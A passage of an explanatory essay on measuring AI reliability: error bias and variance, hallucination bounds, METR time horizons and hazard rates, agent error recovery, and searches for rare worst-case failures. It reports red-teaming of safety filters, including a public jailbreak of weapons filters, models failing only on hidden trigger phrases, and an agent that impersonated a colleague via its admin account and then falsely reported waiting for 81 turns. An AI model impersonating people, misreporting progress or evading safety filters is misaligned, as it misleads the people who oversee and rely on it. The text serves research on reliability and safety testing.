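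Some of the real failures followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem it correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then answered 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems where the answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time.

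All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that models released later that year still made errors on easy problems. It tested them on adding pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits, and most were already making errors at 20 digits. Mistakes in carrying and in lining up the digits accounted for 63% of the errors by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer for every model except the version of Gemini that could run code. The others had to write just the answer, without a calculator, so their error rates don't represent full effort.

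These results don't indicate how often the best models of late 2026 fail on easy questions. The newer evidence comes from repeated tests on harder business tasks, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra still had a pass^20 below 50%.

### Random and systematic errors

An error that comes back in the same form, such as the extra bus, calls for a different remedy from one that comes and goes. Combining the answers from several runs can remove much of the random error but leaves the systematic error in place. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind models make, using the statistical formula

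error = bias² + variance

Here *bias* measures how far a system's average result is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its results differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

In a simple version, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If a system completes a task with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). If the system fails the same tasks every time, all of the error is bias. If it instead fails every task 10% of the time (p = 0.9), the error of 0.1 is 0.01 bias² and 0.09 variance, so the error-incoherence is 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave each option, so switching between wrong answers also counted as variance.

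Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. These questions were harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

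That comparison controls for difficulty but doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the questions may partly explain the pattern. Telling models to reason for longer, rather than selecting runs that happened to be long, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one model. These results don't show how errors change with the length of the task itself.

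Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so the remaining errors became slightly more random, though this trend was noisy. The trend was clearer in small models trained to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, where increasing size reduced bias much more than variance.

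The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputed this in the February 2026 post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argued that the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used on its own, suggests a confused system, although the measure describes only how a system's errors divide between bias and variance. He said a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

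In the pass/fail version of the formula, the share of error due to variance on a task is exactly p, the success rate, so a system that completes every task 99.9% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99.9%. A high value therefore does not indicate whether errors are common. In the comments on RobertM's post, the researchers accepted that their wording had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence. They revised the paper and the accompanying blog post, but maintained that the measure is useful for describing how a system fails when it does fail.

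RobertM also objected that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that it rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two were the small imitation models and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, animals and organisations. Neither helps much to predict the errors of a large language model. The evidence on reasoning length is stronger, because the effect appeared in every model and kind of task the researchers tried.

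Knowing that errors are random doesn't show what causes them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure counts together at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

### Facts missing from the training data

Some questions ask for a fact that a model has no way to work out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Pass^k would count the three answers as a consistent failure, but the changing dates show that the model was guessing.

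Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has never seen. To estimate how many such facts there are, they used a method from Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a sample occur only once, about 20% of further examples from the same source will be new. When asked about an unseen birthday, a model that matches its training text will give a date about as often as people do in that text, and nearly every date it gives will be wrong.

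The resulting lower bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*. It takes the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability and compares their share of the training text with their share of the model's own output. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must get at least 18% of answers wrong. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%. The share of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text altogether. The model could memorise the facts that appear once, so the errors don't have to fall on them.

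The proof relies on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues use a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then show that the model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's, minus small corrections. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, the classifier can't distinguish the true date from a false one, so the model must make errors too.

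The bound assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that it has one correct answer and can be written in only one way, and that test questions come from the same source as the training examples. It also assumes error-free training data. Real data contain errors, but these would normally make a model worse, so the assumption doesn't weaken the argument. Calibration matters more, because the bound can fall to zero if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, since a model with a large δ could improve its fit to the text by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

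An earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered neither questions nor the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about the probabilities of plausible statements missing from the training corpus, the basic 2023 bound becomes meaningless once the corpus is too large compared with the number of those statements. The 2025 bound, by contrast, is meaningless for small samples and gets tighter as N grows.

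Both bounds are consistent with an AI system that never hallucinates. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would no longer match the probabilities of ordinary text. Training after the first stage can also teach a model to abstain, and a search engine can supply some missing facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes accuracy, which can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, from hallucination, which a model can avoid by abstaining.

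The bound also has little bearing on errors in reasoning. When asked how many times the letter D appears in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The correct answer follows from the spelling, so the model wasn't missing a fact. R1, the reasoning version, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model poorly suited to the task, a problem that better training or more reasoning can fix.

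They think hallucinations survive later training largely because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better on average by answering. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, give one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering:

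0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

Some examinations for people, including India's JEE for engineering students, already deduct points for wrong answers.

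## How success falls as tasks get longer

An average benchmark score hides how much the error rate depends on task length. An AI agent that nearly always completes tasks that take a person a minute may fail at most tasks that take a person a month. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured this decline in success since 2025. Researchers disagree about what causes it and about how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time.

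### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. A person took eight hours to do one of the longer tasks, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

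Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took them 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on their own estimates. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

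p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

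A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

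The horizons in the 2025 paper are now out of date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The longest 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

People failed many of the tasks too. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks of up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at longer ones. These results don't show the lowest error rates people can reach, because METR asked them to work as quickly as possible and they started with little knowledge of the project, like a newly hired contractor. In a separate test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the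 maintainers' times would predict. An agent's horizon is therefore much shorter when task length is based on how long someone who already knows the work would take.

### Horizons in 2026

By early 2026, leading models could do most of METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

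On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder collection of tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for such long tasks are estimates.

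The working-week figure also applies to tasks whose results a program can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from the models' scores on other benchmarks. But Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such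 as those with limited resources or an environment that changes during the work.

The speed of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

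Equal steps along METR's scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

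### Constant and falling hazard rates

METR chose its curve because it fits, and the curve doesn't explain why agents fail at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation based on the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If an agent has the same hazard rate throughout a task, its success falls by half with every additional h of human working time:

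p = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for a long task made of independent steps, but with length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The horizon h is a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one number to estimate instead of two. The curve implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which is consistent with a third given the uncertainty of the data. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering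 from errors.

The results for people did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that take 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the mismatch.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors. The curve also combined people of different ability, which alone could make success fall more slowly at long durations.

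In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted *Weibull curves* to METR's data. These allow the hazard rate to change during a task:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The shape k is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, less than 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and more than 1 if it rises. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Hamilton read these estimates as evidence that the hazard rate falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in any given minute of the second. The estimate for people agrees well with the data that troubled Ord. If people complete half of 1.5-hour tasks, a curve with k = 0.37 predicts that they will complete 22% of 12-hour tasks.

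Ord accepted this reading on 4 February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explained that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, but that every model had a shape significantly below 1. The shape had changed little over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower at every point in the task.

### The 99% horizon

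The choice of curve makes little difference to the 50% horizon, because every curve has to pass through the middle of the data. It makes an enormous difference to the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, or 240 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, its 99% horizon is

240 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 240 × 0.0145 ≈ 3.5 minutes

With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it is

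240 × 0.0145^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.21 minutes ≈ 12 seconds

The table adds other success rates and METR's curve, with β set to 0.86 so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 21 seconds | 1.6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 13% |
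| METR's curve | 48 minutes | 69 seconds | 5 seconds | 18% |

The last two curves are close together on day-long tasks and at 80% success, where METR has data, but they differ almost sixfold at 99%. Ord reports an even larger gap between the curves fitted to METR's data, with the Weibull curve's 99% horizon one twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the data, and concluded that nobody knows which is right at such high success rates. There is little reason to trust either curve for tasks of under a second, because nobody has tested them there and a misread instruction may matter more than the length of the task.

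METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of a single length without an error to show that it fails less than 1% of the time at that length.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability. Even if it is right, the time the 99% horizon would take to reach the present 50% horizon depends on how success falls with task length. If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon must double about six times, which would take about 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the Weibull shape is 0.6, it must double about ten times, which would take about three years.

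The same uncertainty applies to the newest models. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate and about two minutes with a Weibull shape of 0.6. Anyone who needs 99% reliability on a half-hour job would have to test the agent on many such jobs, because the 50% horizon is consistent with both estimates.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

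Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, and some are much harder than others of the same length, but Ord and Hamilton treated the curve as if it followed an agent through a single task. Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling hazard rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

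When results from easy and hard tasks are combined, an agent's hazard rate can seem to fall over the course of a task even if it is constant on each kind. Suppose an agent meets the two kinds in equal numbers, and its half-life is 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. On four-hour tasks, it completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45.2% overall. On eight-hour tasks, it completes 71% and 0.4%, or 35.6% overall. Read as one curve, these figures imply that the agent has a 45% chance of surviving the first four hours and, if it does, a 79% chance of surviving the next four. The hazard rate seems to fall steeply because almost all the successes at eight hours come from easy tasks.

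Zhao proved that this works for any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less, which means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Most of the 2025 results met this condition. Such a curve could come from tasks with constant, falling or rising hazard rates. So if the tasks share one Weibull shape and differ only in difficulty, a shape of 0.6 for the whole collection shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. The same applies to the human figure of 0.37, which mixes different people as well as different tasks. It may be lower because the mixture is more varied, even if people and machines correct errors in the same way.

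The 99% horizons in the table describe success across the whole mixture of tasks, so this argument doesn't change them, but it limits what they mean for any one job. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon for the average over all tasks differed by about a factor of ten from the horizon for a task of typical difficulty.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard rate changes during a task, which the curve cannot. If an agent's hazard rate is constant within a task, it is as likely to succeed twice at a four-hour task as once at a comparable eight-hour task. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same four-hour task both succeed is 71% for an easy task and 0.4% for a hard one. The average is 35.6%, the same as for single runs of eight-hour tasks. If the hazard rate falls during a task, two short runs are less likely to both succeed, because each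 includes the riskier early part, and their success rate matches that of a single task longer than eight hours. If the hazard rate rises, the matching task is shorter than eight hours.

METR's repeated runs of each task don't suggest a falling hazard rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. The ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. With a constant hazard rate it would be four times as long, so by this measure the hazard rate rises during a task.

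Zhao's own analysis is more cautious. In the main calculations, no model's confidence interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard rate. Zhao also compared runs from different batches, because runs that METR started at the same time might fail together. All five leading models in METR's original data showed a rising rate, as did three of the five that allowed the comparison in the enlarged collection. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times from the enlarged collection, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. An anonymous paper under review independently reached a similar conclusion about METR's data, with estimated shape parameters above 1, which indicate a rising hazard rate.

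### The same steps in a longer task

All of these calculations rely on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a four-hour task. Researchers can rarely test this with METR's data, because each task has only one length and the scores record only whether the agent finished. If eight-hour tasks are harder from the start than four-hour tasks, success will fall faster with length, and the calculation will show a rising hazard rate even if the rate doesn't rise during any task.

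Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. The results stay between 0 and 9. Each 48-step chain begins with the same 24 steps as its short version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning switched on, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length.

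When the task ended at step 24, the model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 (72%). Further experiments with new chains gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did so well at 24 steps that Zhao compared 48 steps with 96 and found a gap of 31.5 points, though up to 9 of those points may come from runs without a readable answer.

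Zhao then tested the effect of longer lists separately from the effect of asking for more steps. Giving Qwen3-8B lists of 48 entries but asking for only the first 24 results lowered its score by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 results lowered it only slightly further. The longer lists added 144 tokens, or pieces of text, to the prompt, a tiny fraction of what such models can take in. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more steps also clearly lowered the score.

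Errors also became more common later in a run. If the hazard rate had stayed constant or fallen during the 48-step chains, the share of runs with no errors would have been at least the square of the share that got the first 24 steps right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that. This comparison uses only chains of one length, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level for short chains. In practice, someone would have to check the result at the halfway point.

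The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail and that the hazard rate can rise within a task, but not that either happens in METR's tasks. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and multiplying numbers from a list is very different from repairing software, where an agent can run a test and discover a mistake. A day-long software task may or may not begin with more material to read than an hour-long one. Zhao recommends that testers build tasks of several lengths with the same beginning and record at fixed points whether each run is still correct.

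### Errors that lead to further errors

Zhao's chains measure the chance of a first error. After that error, the agent's success depends partly on whether the error misleads it. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from that of length by planting different shares of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work. Some models became less accurate late in the task even when every answer in the record was right, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

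Larger models were less affected by length but still did worse when they could see errors. Pretraining may explain this, since a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. Sinha and colleagues suggested that reasoning models avoid this effect because their later training rewards correct results, or because the system deletes earlier reasoning before each new turn. Reasoning can thus prevent one error from causing more, but it did not keep the error rate constant in the two models Zhao tested, both of which reasoned before answering.

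An early comparison by Kwa and colleagues also suggests that agents have become better at trying something else when an action fails. They read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not strictly comparable, because o1 solved the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones.

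Recovery from errors still seems to be weak in several of the systems studied in 2026, including the Qwen3-8B agent, which corrected only about a fifth of its erroneous steps. Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible much later. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive error, and in 37 of those the traced error came earlier.

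In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample exaggerates how bad agents are at recovery because it includes only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded. It shows how unrecovered errors persist, but measuring how often agents recover would also require the successful runs.

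Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. It could have corrected the error in a minute if it had checked whom it had written to.

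Some failures had little to do with the agent's judgement. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error came from a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

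## Searches for rare and worst-case failures

A failure rate measures how often a system fails on ordinary inputs, such as the questions users normally send. A system with a very low failure rate can still always fail on some inputs. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when a question contains a certain odd phrase, and ordinary users type that phrase once in a billion questions. Its failure rate on ordinary questions is one in a billion, or nine nines of reliability, but anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

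Training tends to produce this pattern because developers adjust a model to lower its average error over a large set of examples, and an input that almost never occurs barely affects that average. A test made from similar examples will miss the same inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give three reasons why such inputs still matter: a widely used model may receive far more inputs in use than in training, conditions may change so that rare inputs become common, and attackers may deliberately look for them.

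Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to come up in practice. A successful attack therefore doesn't show how often a system fails in normal use.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, whose 99.997% success rate Vance compared with that of drivers, tried to train a system that would never fail at one simple task. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated every such continuation that the filter missed as a catastrophe.

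The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 examples that people had labelled, then used *adversarial training*, searching for inputs that make a model fail and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then found more with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

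The researchers tested the final filter on 100,033 ordinary snippets, and it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. The error rate is one in about 1,200 if each injury counts as an opportunity for error, or one in 50,000 if each snippet does, so this choice alone changes the result by more than one and a half nines. The filter had also missed two before adversarial training, but the test was too small to detect a modest improvement from that training, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate as high as one in 390. The low error rate came largely from a strict threshold, with the filter rejecting any snippet it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. It therefore also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones.

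Deliberate searching found failures much faster. Contractors using the rewriting tool took 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the original filter missed, and 26 minutes after adversarial training. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per filter. In the worst example for the original filter, a character was revealed to have only one hand left, while the worst for the final filter only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, so a more skilled attacker would have made the filter look worse. Redwood acknowledged later in 2022 that the project had fallen well short of its aim.

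Later projects have also made attacks harder but not impossible. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of a program that identifies errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an AI attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% but also lowered the program's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. When the researchers retrained the attacker, it found a new weakness.

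In 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its model from helping people make chemical and other weapons. An early version also refused many harmless questions. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without finding a single method that got past the filters on most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a less restrictive version, and someone found such a method in about a week.

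### Forecasts from a small test

Developers may test a model on a thousand queries before it answers billions. If nothing goes wrong in the test, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the rule of three. Jones and colleagues got more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show a certain behaviour. A query that gets a harmless answer in the test may still have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful one next time.

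They forecast the highest elicitation probabilities with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the shape known as Gumbel. They first converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

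score = −ln(−ln p)

If the assumption holds, the scores of the riskiest queries lie on a straight line

score = c + d × ln(n)

where one query in n has at least that score. The researchers fitted the constants c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. The developer can calculate this even if the model answered every test query harmlessly.

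For the main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold.

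Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave worse forecasts, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. That method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Many low-risk queries can together make a harmful answer likely. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on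 average. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and they assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. The method can also miss a failure with a rare trigger. If no test query contains the odd phrase from the earlier example, the ten highest scores don't indicate what the phrase would do.

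### Sampling and extrapolation from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler problem in which they could check the estimates. They took three tiny language models and eight kinds of random text, and asked how often each model would choose a particular next token. By running the models on 4.3 billion texts of each kind, they found tokens that the models chose between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

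*Importance sampling* uses inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, and gives each input a weight to correct for the alteration:

probability = average of f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if input x causes the event and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often x normally occurs, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the altered distribution. Suppose one text in a million contains a certain word, and a model fails on 80% of the texts that do. A tester who puts the word into half of the texts will see failures in 40% of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimate is

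0.4 × 0.000002 = 0.0000008

which is the correct probability.

In practice the tester doesn't know which word to add, so Wu and Hilton used the model's *gradients*, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. One version of their method adjusted the probability of each token in the text separately. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered. The first version worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

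Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, needs no example of the rare event. The more successful version records internal activity just before the model chooses a token and splits each record into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the rare token.

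Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both methods beat random sampling. But importance sampling fails if the search can't find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into an apparently random number. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen number, but the probability that a random text produces it is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only after a well-hidden signal.

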